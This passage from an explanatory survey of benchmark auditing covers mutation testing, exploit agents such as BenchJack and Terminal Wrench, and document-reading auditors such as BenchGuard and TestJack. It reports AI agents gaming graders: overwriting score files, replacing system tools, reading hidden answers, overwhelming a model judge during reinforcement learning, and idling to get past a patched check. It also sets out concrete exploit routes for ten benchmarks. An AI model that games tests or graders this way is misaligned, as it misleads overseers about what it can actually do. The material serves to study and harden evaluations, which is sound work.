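*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison but reported far fewer suspect tasks. A model wrote extra tests for each task, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, two overlapping subsets of SWE-bench. In one task, a plotting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The official test only covered gaps in both inputs at once, so it passed an agent's patch that raised an error when only one input had gaps.

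UTBoost found 345 wrong patches by adding new tests and by repairing the parser, the script that reads the test logs. The new tests exposed 170 wrong patches in Lite and 92 in Verified. The repaired parser exposed 64 in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. When a log entry ran over two lines, the original parser could record a comment as the name of a test and then fail to track the real one. Better tests alone would not have fixed this flaw, because it was in the parser.

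### Adding tests until the mutants fail

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) uses mutants to repair graders as well as to assess them. Traditional mutation tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. SWE-ABS instead uses a language model to write plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix that still pass the existing tests.

In the first stage, a model writes new tests from the issue, the reference and the old tests, and rewrites any that depend too closely on how the reference is implemented. The system then traces which lines are connected to the fix and asks for tests of any that remain untested. The second stage creates the mutants. A majority vote of three model judgments labels each mutant as relevant to the issue or not, and as equivalent to the reference or not. If an equivalent mutant fails, a test is too strict and the model loosens it. If a wrong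 mutant passes, the model writes a test to catch it.

The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Most of the gain came from asking a stronger model for more tests. These initial tests rejected patches on 190 tasks, covering untested lines raised the count to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251.

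The researchers still had to inspect the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, and they found 53 tasks where a test enforced an incidental choice in the reference. The rewriting step and the equivalence vote had missed these tests. The figures above reflect manual corrections to those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

Even some accepted findings are debatable. One issue asked for a database client to pass the password through an environment variable, using a Python function that requires text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The official test used a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 fail the new test, which uses a password that is not text. These patches are wrong if users may supply a number as a password, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention that.

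Rajan measured how often model-written tests are faulty. He asked a model for wrong patches to 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 14 tasks accepted at least one. Running the tests confirmed that these patches pass, but whether they are wrong depends mostly on the model having followed Rajan's instructions. He then had a model write tests to block these patches on 11 weak tasks. Another model judged whether each test would work and approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks. When Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, six failed on the reference solution. One expected a function to decode HTML when the function encodes it.

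Running every new test against the reference caught 65 faulty tests among the 105 that gave a clear result. With this check and the model allowed to retry, 9 of the 11 tasks ended with tests that passed on the reference and that the judge expected to catch the wrong patches. Rajan's study is small and has a single author, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias when models wrote whole graders from the task alone. On Terminal-Bench, the graders that their own system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Adding model-written tests to a lenient grader can easily make it too strict, and checking against the reference reveals this only when a test rejects the reference.

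### Mistakes that mutants do not imitate

A high mutation score is useful only if the mutants resemble the mistakes that agents make, and the audits of SWE-bench suggest that the simplest mutants do not. Deleting a line or a block imitates an agent that forgot something, but only 4 of the 77 divergent patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined differed because they lacked a change that the reference made. Another 21 did something extra, 36 made the same change in a different way, and 16 took an approach unrelated to the reference. Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, 8 were wrong because of an extra change.

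Mechanical edits to numbers and comparisons do little better. Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that the SWE-ABS tests had rejected, and found 47 with faulty logic, 35 with incomplete fixes, 6 with boundary errors and 1 with an off-by-one error. These figures are for bug fixes and may not carry over to a benchmark like τ²-bench, where skipping one action or getting one argument wrong is a likely failure.

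Yao and colleagues found that plausible mutants written by a model still miss many real mistakes, though they should resemble them more closely than other mutants do. They ran SWE-ABS on three newer benchmarks and compared it with TestJack, which examines each agent's answer before writing tests for it. TestJack had rejected 1,265 passing answers, and SWE-ABS rejected 248. About 125 were in both sets, so SWE-ABS recovered 9.9% of TestJack's findings. Yao and colleagues treat TestJack's verdicts as the standard, which favours their tool. Their explanation is still plausible: SWE-ABS writes its tests before any agent has attempted the task, so its mutants have to be guesses at the mistakes agents will make.

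No choice of mutants will reveal a requirement that is missing from both the reference and the grader. The faulty ETL reference described earlier, for example, files every transaction under "unknown customer". An auditor can't remove the customer-matching step from the reference or the check for it from the grader, because neither exists. A model might add the step to the reference, but the grader would pass both versions, so the audit would record the change as harmless.

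Differential testing has a slightly better chance of finding the flaw, as long as some agent does the work that the reference leaves out. That agent's pipeline would link 990 transactions to the right customers, and the comparison would flag it for disagreeing with the reference. An automatic rule that trusts the reference would mark the agent's answer wrong, but a person who knew what the database was for would see that the error was in the reference.

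## Agents that try to score without doing the task

An exploit agent is told to score as high as possible without doing the task. Unlike mutation testing, this method doesn't need a correct answer to corrupt. It also avoids much of the oracle problem, because nobody has to judge whether an answer that plainly skips the task is correct. For example, a script that sends canned replies to every task in a benchmark cannot have solved them, so any marks it earns are false accepts.

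### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, puts the coding agent Claude Code through three main stages.

1. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how it grades. It notes every point where something the tested model controls reaches the grader, and lists every task.
2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code against eight classes of flaw. For each suspected flaw it cites the file and line, rates the severity and names the tasks affected.
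3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that runs the benchmark in the official way, usually with scripted replies in place of the model's. It runs the program, studies the tasks that still fail and improves the exploit. A further pass checks that the exploit keeps to the rules.

Under the rules, the exploit may not alter the benchmark beforehand and may use only information and actions available to a tested model.

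Wang and colleagues target the score because it is easier to verify than a finding. Their flaw scan therefore produces suspected flaws, and the last stage confirms only those that the exploit uses.

During the first two stages the agent can also run static analysis tools. Wang and colleagues say fixed rules cover logic errors poorly, including faulty scoring logic and model judges that obey instructions hidden in an answer. They do not measure how many flaws the rules would have found alone, but their claim fits the ETL grader, which has no faulty line for a rule to match because its flaw is a missing comparison.

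### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues drew their classes from past incidents of reward hacking. The last column counts the benchmarks for which they list the class as a major flaw. Some benchmarks have two major flaws.

| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
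| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Prompt injection | A model judge may take text in an answer as an instruction | 0 |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes by merely containing the expected text | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gap | Some path through the scoring code skips a check or defaults to a pass | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader reads results that the agent could have written | 4 |
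| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | 0 |

Every class of flaw describes a way to score too high, and none covers unstated assumptions or exploitable task framing. Weak string matching and logic gaps come closest to specification gaps, and most of the other classes are infrastructure flaws.

### Ten benchmarks and no tasks solved

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the audit. On nine of them it earned nearly full marks without solving any task. The table gives the main trust error behind each exploit, and the share of tasks that BenchJack could still hack after one round of patches.

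| Benchmark | Trust error | Hacked at first | Hacked after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | The grader runs a submitted answer as code | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| FrontierSWE (long coding tasks) | The agent can write the file that holds the score | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | Anyone can recompute the hidden answers from public data | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
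| NetArena (network management) | The grader runs submitted code inside its own process | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| OSWorld (desktop use) | The grader relies on files and settings that the agent controls | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | The tests run with tools that the agent can replace | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Submitted code can overwrite the script that reads the test results | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
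| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | Submitted code can change the test results as the tests run | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | The tests run with tools that the agent can replace | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | The agent's browser can open the file that holds the answers | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |

These figures measure what is possible, and BenchJack had the advantage of reading the graders' source code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that a model might struggle to construct some of them. The WebArena figure is also somewhat inflated because some of its tasks use a model judge, and the exploit scripted the judge's replies as well as the agent's, which a model under test could not normally do.

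Models in training find weaknesses like these unprompted. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes a reinforcement learning run that used the benchmark's grader for reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages, which overwhelmed the model judge and caused false accepts. Adding a style check stopped this.

### One flaw for every task, or one flaw for each

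BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, and most of them affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures are relatively few, but each tends to make every task exploitable. Logic gaps and places where the grader runs the agent's text as code are more common, and an agent usually has to exploit them one task at a time, even once it understands the weakness.

The difference probably comes from how developers build benchmarks. All the tasks usually share one program that starts the agent, runs the grader and records the score, so a fault in it affects every task. Developers tend to write the scoring logic separately for each task or type of task, so a fault there usually affects fewer tasks. OSWorld is an exception. One task's grader ran text from the agent's machine as code on the computer that scored all the other tasks, so a flaw in a single task exposed the full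 benchmark.

BenchJack's instructions are to keep the exploit simple and cover as many tasks as possible, which also steers it towards flaws that many tasks share. Once a shared flaw gives full marks on every task, the agent has no reason to demonstrate a gap in one grader. It could list the ETL grader's missing customer check as a suspected flaw and never confirm it.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections, telling models to pass without solving the task as intended. They confirmed that 331 tasks were hackable, with exploits specific to each task. Of the 3,632 successful hacks in the final data, 2,243 passed the tests without any meaningful logic, and 428 replaced system tools or libraries. These categories overlap, but most hacks exploited missing checks in the tests.

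*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from the same attempts. One task asked for a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. An agent's script ignored the data and inferred each disk's health from its name, such as "healthy_ssd", and the grader passed it. This is a specification gap, and the agents found it without seeing the grader's source code. So exploit agents can find missing requirements as well as faults in the grading code, at least when someone directs them at individual tasks.

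### Patching and attacking again

BenchJack can also act as the attacker in a loop. A coding agent reads the exploit and the list of flaws and patches the benchmark, then BenchJack attacks the patched version. The loop stops when BenchJack finds no new exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, but new ones often replaced them. The share of hacked tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. On AgentBench, none of the 135 tasks hacked after the patch were among the 300 hacked before it. BenchJack could no longer hack the database tasks but had found a way to hack the operating-system tasks.

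Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the agent controls the process, user account or container that produces the results the grader reads. For example, 23% of SWE-bench Pro tasks remained hackable after patches gave the tests a read-only workspace, moved the outputs elsewhere and cut off the network. In SWE-bench Verified, where the grader still relied on output from the container that ran the submitted code, 80% remained hackable. When the agent and grader fully share a container, the agent can often replace the patched file.

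Further rounds on the four benchmarks that had responded brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a stronger attacker might. Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds of a similar loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, using a weaker model for both attack and repair. Afterward, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 63% of its attempts to cheat when it could read the grader's source, down from 99%.

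### Wrong patches that look like work

BenchJack's exploits do none of the task, so they are easy to tell from real solutions. The wrong patches that Rajan collected, described earlier, are subtler, because Claude Sonnet 4 had to write them so that they changed a program's behavior and still passed its tests.

Of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 14 accepted such a patch, nine in the first round and five only after the model had seen the logs of its failures. Rajan also made one attempt at each of 20 tasks sampled from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used for training. Sixteen gave a clear result, and four of those accepted the patch.

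With samples this small, a standard 95% interval runs from about 18% to 42% for the SWE-bench figure and from about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. All 14 hackable SWE-bench tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may not hold for the other ten. Rajan calls the R2E-Gym rate a lower bound because more attempts would find more weak tasks, but it is a lower bound only if all four accepted patches are wrong.

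To see whether the weakness affects real scores, Rajan compared results from 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human raters had judged equally hard, models passed the hackable ones more often, by an average of 14 percentage points. The difference was in this direction for 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan reports a narrow interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points, but every submission faced the same 49 tasks, so adding submissions gives little information about tasks outside the sample. If the 14 hackable tasks were easier for some reason that the raters missed, nearly every model would show the effect. Rajan also did not examine whether the passing patches were wrong.

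When Rajan tried to repair the weak tasks, letting the model retry helped most. With retries, 9 of the 11 tasks had a usable repair. Only 3 did when he discarded the 65 model-written tests that failed on the reference solution and didn't let the model try again. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

### Correct answers that fail

An exploit agent would not have reported those 65 faulty tests, because its only signal is the score. When a grader rejects a correct answer, the agent gets the same zero as for a failed exploit and tries something else. By contrast, OpenAI's human reviewers found that many SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct solutions.

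Access to the grader's source can make this blind spot worse. Suppose again that the ETL grader requires the catch-all record to have the number 0, but the instruction never mentions this. An agent that reads the check will write 0 without recording that an honest solver could not have known about the requirement.

The loop of attacks and patches also favours strictness, because a grader that rejects more answers is harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remain hackable after each round but not how many honest solutions still pass. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. BenchJack had earned marks on these by declaring failure at once, so the patch accepts that declaration only after three other actions. An agent that correctly declared a task impossible at the start would now fail, while BenchJack got past the new check by idling first.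 Another patch gives zero on any task whose expected result comes from the machine the agent controls, so these tasks count as secure even though no answer can pass.

Zeng and colleagues measured the cost of patching without regard to honest solutions. In their full method, a patch must survive three checks:

- A model reviews the patch to see whether it weakens or changes what the task requires.
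- Known legitimate solutions must still pass.
- A fresh agent, which sees only the instruction, must be able to solve the task honestly.

| Terminal-Bench graders | Opus 5's honest attempts that pass | Opus 5's attacks that succeed when it can read the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| After repair with all three checks | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| After repair with no checks | 71.2% | 57.5% |

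An auditor who looked only at the attacks would choose the repair with no checks, although it lowered honest success by 22 points. The fresh solver exposed one problem that the known solutions had not. On a task to write a program that classifies images, 11 earlier solutions passed a patched grader. The fresh solver's solution also needed a file that the patched grader no longer copied, so it failed, and the loop rejected the patch.

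These checks guard against strictness that a repair introduces. An unjustified requirement in the original grader would probably survive, because the loop does not search for such requirements and its review rejects patches that weaken a substantive check. *Gaia2* tested its grader in a more balanced way. It altered action sequences known to be correct, keeping some valid and making others invalid, and checked that the grader accepted the valid ones and rejected the invalid ones.

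### Shortcut or solution

Exploit agents also cannot reliably distinguish cheating from solving the task. In the final *Terminal Wrench* data, agents told to find a way around the task made 4,848 attempts that passed the grader. A model judge classed 1,216 of these, a quarter, as honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the honest solutions, nearly half of its passing attempts, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting every pass as a hack would therefore have overstated the number of hacks, by an amount that depended on the model.

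Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had confirmed a hack, and found no false alarms. This check does not show how many hacks the judge mistook for honest work. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a model can separate known hacks from honest runs. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the model caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

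BenchJack mostly avoids this problem by not attempting the tasks, but it still needs a rule about which methods count as hacking. Its prompts forbid the agent to cheat by downloading files, yet Wang and colleagues count the MLE-bench exploit as a success, although it downloads a contest's public data and rebuilds the hidden answers from it. Their general principle allows any action available to a tested model, and MLE-bench gives its agents internet access. Whether the exploit is legitimate therefore depends on which rule applies.

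*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants specific loopholes in its tasks, so a fixed rule can flag any agent that uses one. No person or model has to interpret the transcript. The method is suited to measuring how often models cheat, but it cannot identify loopholes that nobody planted.

The ETL grader has that sort of loophole. An exploit agent might file every transaction under "unknown customer", earn full marks and report success. Unless the instruction asks the agent to link transactions to customers, a judge could reasonably classify that pipeline as an honest solution and drop it from the audit.

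## Models that check a task's documents against each other

An exploit agent learns of a flaw only when its score goes up. A reviewer can notice one just by reading the task's files, for example when the instruction names one input file and the reference solution opens another. The reviewer doesn't need to know the right answer to see that the two documents disagree, and the disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong. Language models can now do this reading for cents per task, so part of the work that advocates credit to manual review no longer needs a person.

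### Four documents in one prompt

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, introduced a tool called BenchGuard in April 2026. For each task it sends a language model a single prompt containing the instruction, the reference solution, the grader's code and a description of the environment. The model runs nothing. The prompt takes it through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what output, metric and computation the task requires.
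2. Trace the reference solution line by line, and compare its metric, files, columns, algorithm and output format with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader, and ask whether it checks what the instruction requests, accepts every valid format and uses sensible tolerances.
4. List what the instruction leaves out, and keep only the omissions that a solver couldn't fill by looking at the files. A solver can look up the name of a column, but not the author's choice of statistical threshold.
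5. Check the environment for wrong paths, missing packages and resource limits.
6. Merge the notes into a report. If one fix would resolve two findings, they count as one. If someone could fix half of a finding and leave the other half, it counts as two.

Each finding cites lines of code and includes a severity, a suggested repair and the model's confidence that the flaw is real. The model drops findings with confidence below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated, so the share of findings rated 0.8 that are real may not be 80%.

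Another rule in the prompt requires the model to assign a flaw to the instruction when it could lie in either the instruction or the reference, unless the reference is wrong whatever the instruction requires. The reasoning is that reference programs usually come from existing code and are fairly complete, while task authors tend to leave their own assumptions out of the instruction. If the ETL grader and the reference both use the number 0 for the catch-all record and the instruction doesn't mention it, BenchGuard should therefore report one flaw, in the instruction.

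BenchJack's eight classes all cover ways to score too high, but three of BenchGuard's five categories of grader flaw cover graders that reject valid work: a judge tied to one implementation, a script that doesn't handle every valid format, and a script that expects identical output from a random process. The other two, wrong tolerances and a mismatch with the instruction, can make a grader too strict or too lenient. BenchGuard has no category specifically for a missing check, although the ETL grader's gap would fit under the mismatch.

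### Twelve defects that reviewers had passed

ScienceAgentBench contains 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as biology and geoscience. Its creators and nine subject experts had checked it over several rounds. Tu and colleagues then ran BenchGuard on it with five models from three companies and reported 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

One task's instruction named ecg_1000hz.csv as the file to analyse, but its reference solution read bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. BenchGuard suggested changing the instruction to name the file that ships with the task. Another task required a ranked list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. The grader searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a list in the requested notation would fail.

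| Where the fault lies | Defects | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7 | Wrong input file, wrong output path, wrong grouping for the analysis, unspecified method, unspecified output format, a singular name confused with a plural one, a requirement that nobody can meet |
| Reference solution | 4 | Pearson's r confused with R², wrong deforestation rate, contaminated test data, mismatched column dimensions |
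| Grader | 1 | Drug names in place of SMILES |
| Environment | 0 | |

The unspecified method and format are unstated assumptions, a kind of flaw that a model should be able to find by reading the instruction. The count of seven instruction faults may be too high, because the model was prompted to blame the instruction when in doubt.

Tu and colleagues attribute such errors to "solution fixation", in which task writers who know their own implementation stop noticing which of its choices a stranger could not guess. They do not test this explanation, and tedium could also explain the wrong file, since comparing file names across 102 tasks is tedious for a person but trivial for a model. Anyone who compared the two documents would have seen the mismatch, so the case shows that reviewers missed an error, but not that they were unable to see it.

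From the documents alone, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the exact cause of 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, the other four models identified 7 each, and all five together identified 11. These figures only compare the models with one another. They don't measure recall, the share of all real defects that an audit finds, because the audit itself produced the list of 12, which leaves out any defect that no model noticed. To measure recall, an auditor needs a list that someone else compiled, such as the expert revisions of the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench that Tu and colleagues also used.

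False alarms are also hard to count. When the models also saw an agent's program for each task, they reported 194 findings on the 12 defective tasks, and 77 of these matched no confirmed defect. Tu and colleagues judged 36 of the 77 to be generic complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm, and 16 to be reports of concrete contradictions that the benchmark's authors had not confirmed. They give no comparable count for the other 90 tasks, where a finding would be either a false alarm or a new defect. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild programs, the same method raised 114 findings on 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers had confirmed some and were still reviewing the rest.

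The ScienceAgentBench team later released a corrected version of the benchmark, starting from BenchGuard's findings. Of five scores for the Qwen3 family of open models, four rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. The repairs therefore corrected some errors that had lowered scores and others that had raised them, but they changed the scores of these fairly weak models only slightly.

### An auditor and a refuter

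Veritas, the study whose auditor reported the ETL grader's missing customer check, used a second model to review suspected flaws before counting them. Zhang and colleagues had an auditor model read the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, about 43,000 lines of code. Each finding then had to pass a series of checks.

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| The auditor reports a flaw | 723 |
| The cited code exists and matches the description | 715 |
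| A second model, the refuter, cannot refute it | 158 |
| The researchers run it as a concrete answer against the real grader | 70 |
| The answer scores as the auditor predicted | 36 |

The refuter sees only the finding and the source code. It can reject a finding on six grounds:

- The auditor misread the code.
- Nothing ever calls the code in question.
- Another check would catch the problem first.
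- The behavior is the intended design.
- The auditor invented its numbers.
- The auditor overstated the severity.

A finding counts as refuted if there is any doubt about it. Of the 565 rejected findings (which seem to include the eight with bad citations), 83% were rejected for flagging intended design or overstating severity, and only 4% for inventing numbers or misreading code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auditor exaggerates problems but rarely invents them.

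Rejecting a finding as intended design is risky for this kind of flaw, because a specification gap looks the same in the source code as a check the author chose to leave out. A refuter reading the ETL grader could reasonably have said that it was meant to compare only five counts. That finding survived, but refuters rejected about 470 others as intended design or overstated severity. The study does not describe anyone rereading a sample of them, so it cannot show how many were real.

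Of the 70 findings the researchers ran, 36 scored as predicted, 2 did not, and 1 failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks in the researchers' environment. These runs show only what score the grader gives. Whether the answer deserved that score still depends on the two models' judgment, although the clearest cases require little judgment.

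In one such case the grader for a survival analysis searches the submitted script for five text patterns. A single line that never executes can satisfy all five, and the grader passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Another grader scores a list of genes that a disease is supposed to affect. It uses precision:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of listed genes that are affected, and FP is the number of listed genes that are not. The grader counts only affected genes, so FP is always zero. Suppose 500 of 20,000 genes are affected and an answer lists all 20,000. Its true precision is 2.5%, but the grader calculates 100%, and the answer also includes every affected gene. Noticing this flaw takes some knowledge of what precision is for, which current models have.

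Executed findings show that 27 of the 82 graders are defective. Adding the findings that survived the refuter without a conclusive run raises the total to 62. The true number is probably between the two, though it could be higher because the refuter is strict. Zhang and colleagues also tested the auditor on one grader they had written to be correct and one with a planted flaw. It reported nothing on the first and found the flaw in the second, which is reassuring but covers only two cases.

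### Reading the answers that passed

TestJack, the auditor of coding benchmarks described earlier, reads a fifth document, the answer that an agent submitted. It examines only answers that passed the official tests. An audit agent works with three copies of the project: one with the submitted patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. Official tests that pass on the third copy are no evidence that a patch works. The audit agent splits the instruction into separate requirements, looks for parts of the submitted patch that the official tests never run, and searches for signs of cheating such as hard-coded results. For each suspected fault, it writes a witness test that must pass on the reference patch and fail on the submitted one.

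A second agent, the reviewer, then compares every test with the instruction. It is not allowed to use the reference to infer what the task requires, and it rejects tests that demand details nobody requested, such as an exact error message. If the answer fails at least one of the remaining tests, TestJack counts it as refuted.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing answers from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

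| Benchmark | Passing answers | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks of long software projects) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

Most of the total comes from DeepSWE, and without it the share falls to 18.6%. The high rate there is surprising because Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined. Its tasks ask for whole new features, and a longer list of requirements may give an answer more ways to miss one.

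Some refutations are hard to dispute. One task asked for Navidrome, a music server, to store the image files that belong to each album, and the instruction required a new database column. The official grader ran a single test, which checked that a directory scan collected the name of an image. A patch by GPT-5.6 passed this test but never created the column, so it couldn't store what it collected. TestJack's test set up the database as the application does and checked for the column. The patch also fails the project's own database tests, which the benchmark doesn't run. In a DeepSWE task, a patch made compressed data look smaller than a baseline by cutting off the last byte, which ruined the file. The official test compared only the lengths.

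Yao and colleagues don't report that people reviewed even a sample of the refutations behind the total of 1,545, and they don't estimate how many are mistaken. They do work through several cases in detail, and they concede that the wording of the Open Library task partly excuses the answer they refuted. Their safeguards are the reference and the reviewer agent. GPT-5.5 ran the whole audit, so the agent that wrote a test and the agent that approved it may share a misreading.

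### Two versions that disagree

TestJack has a cheaper version, and comparing it with the full audit gives some idea of how far to trust the total. The cheaper version first compares the instruction with the official tests and writes extra tests before looking at any answer. It then audits up to three randomly chosen answers per task and runs every witness test from those audits on all the other answers to the same task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon this cost $4,037, which implies a full-audit cost of roughly $26,000, or $9 per answer.

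The full audit refuted 1,265 of the 2,931 passing answers on these benchmarks and the cheaper version refuted 1,863, but only about 916 answers were refuted by both. The cheaper version therefore refuted some 950 answers that the full audit did not, each because the answer failed a test that the reference passed. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague prompts rather than incorrect tests. If so, many of the extra refutations are unfair to the agents; otherwise, the full audit misses many real faults. People would need to review a sample to determine which is the case.

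The cheaper version also shows how much can be found from the documents alone. Tests written before any answer was available caught only 13.4% of the answers that the full audit refuted. Adding audits of sampled answers raised this to 72.4%.

One DeepSWE task asked for a new cookie store in httpx, a Python library for web requests, and 42 answers had passed. The instruction listed the kinds of input that the store must accept, and the official tests covered all but one. It also required the store to work wherever the library accepts cookies, but the tests tried it in only one place. Comparing the instruction with the tests exposed both gaps, and tests written to fill them refuted 11 answers. Reading three of the remaining answers then revealed mistakes that no list of requirements would suggest. One answer treated a dot at the end of a domain name like a dot at the start, so it accepted a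 cookie that it should have rejected. Tests for these mistakes refuted 13 more answers.

BenchGuard's results on ScienceAgentBench are similar. When given an agent's program, GPT-5.4 identified the exact cause of 10 of the 12 defects, up from 7 without it, and the five models together identified all 12. The prompt includes a warning that the agent may be wrong and presents the program as one plausible reading of the task. Human reviewers get similar evidence from transcripts, where an unexpected but sensible attempt shows that the instruction allows more than its author meant.

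### Blaming the answer or the prompt

TestJack's majority rule for vague prompts covers only requirements that the prompt implies. If the audit agent can quote a clause that states the requirement, every answer that fails the test is wrong, however many fail. For an implied requirement q, a model "skips" q when most of its passing answers fail the test for it, and the rule uses the share of models that do so:

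ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with a passing answer

The prompt is at fault when ρ(q), the share of models with passing answers that skip the requirement, exceeds 1/2. Suppose six models have passing answers. If three skip the requirement, ρ is 0.5 and every failing answer is wrong. If four skip it, ρ is 0.67 and no failing answer is wrong.

In one case where the rule attributed the fault to the prompt, the task was to add alerts to a monitoring tool that declares a website recovered after two successful checks in a row. The prompt doesn't specify whether the counter of successes resets to zero before or after the tool reports the recovery. The reference reports 0, and all seven audited answers report 2. Either is reasonable, and one more sentence in the prompt would have removed the ambiguity.

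By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts are underspecified, although their authors wrote them from scratch and reviewed them. The rule works less well where few models took part. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, every answer came from GPT-5.6, so ρ could only be 0 or 1 and would reflect one model's habits rather than what any reader could infer. Yao and colleagues report applying the rule to tests from the cheaper version but do not say how many of the 1,545 refutations it would remove.

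### What these readers take as given

TestJack assumes the reference solution is correct when deciding what a test should expect. The cheaper version rewrites a failing test until the reference passes or the attempts run out, so mistakes by the task's author stay hidden. Four of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects were in the reference. A test that expected the correct deforestation rate would have failed on the reference, so a procedure like TestJack's would have discarded it. BenchGuard can report an error in the reference, but it assumes the reference is correct whenever the instruction could be at fault instead.

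TestJack's reviewer must treat the instruction as the "sole product-behavior authority". BenchGuard can find the instruction incomplete or at odds with the other files, but it has no separate statement of what the task's author wanted, so it can often establish that two documents conflict without being able to choose between them. For the drug task, Tu and colleagues suggest either changing the grader to accept SMILES or changing the instruction to ask for names. Either repair would make the documents consistent, but the resulting tasks would test slightly different skills. Only someone who knows which skill the task was meant to test can choose, and Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every change.

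## Unstated assumptions and missing checks found by human reviewers

Reviewers can better judge whether a task's files match its author's intent if they work out what the task requires before seeing how the grader checks it.

### Reading the instruction before the answer

For a task graded by tests, a careful review has five steps:

1. Read the instruction alone and write down everything an answer must do.
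2. List several different solutions that would satisfy it, including some that the author probably did not think of.
3. Open the tests and look for the words in the instruction that justify each check. A check without any may enforce an unstated assumption, and any listed solution that would fail it is a likely false reject.
4. Go back to the requirements and ask which check would fail if an answer ignored each one. A requirement with no check is a specification gap.
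5. Open the reference solution last. Look for incidental choices that the tests copy from it, and for requirements that it does not meet.

Suppose the instruction for the ETL pipeline is to produce clean records, each linked to its customer, but the grader also requires the catch-all record to have the number 0. A reviewer's notes might look like this.

| Item | In the instruction | Checked by the grader | Note |
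|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rows removed | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| Each transaction linked to its customer | Yes | No | Specification gap |
| Catch-all record has the number 0 | No | Yes | Unstated assumption |
| Refunds kept separate from purchases | No | No | Matters if analysts will add up spending |

Steps 3 and 4 produce the first three rows. Only a reviewer who knows what the analysts will do with the database would add the last row.

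The order matters because a reviewer who has already seen the reference solution knows that the catch-all record is number 0 and may not notice that this is missing from the instruction.

### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

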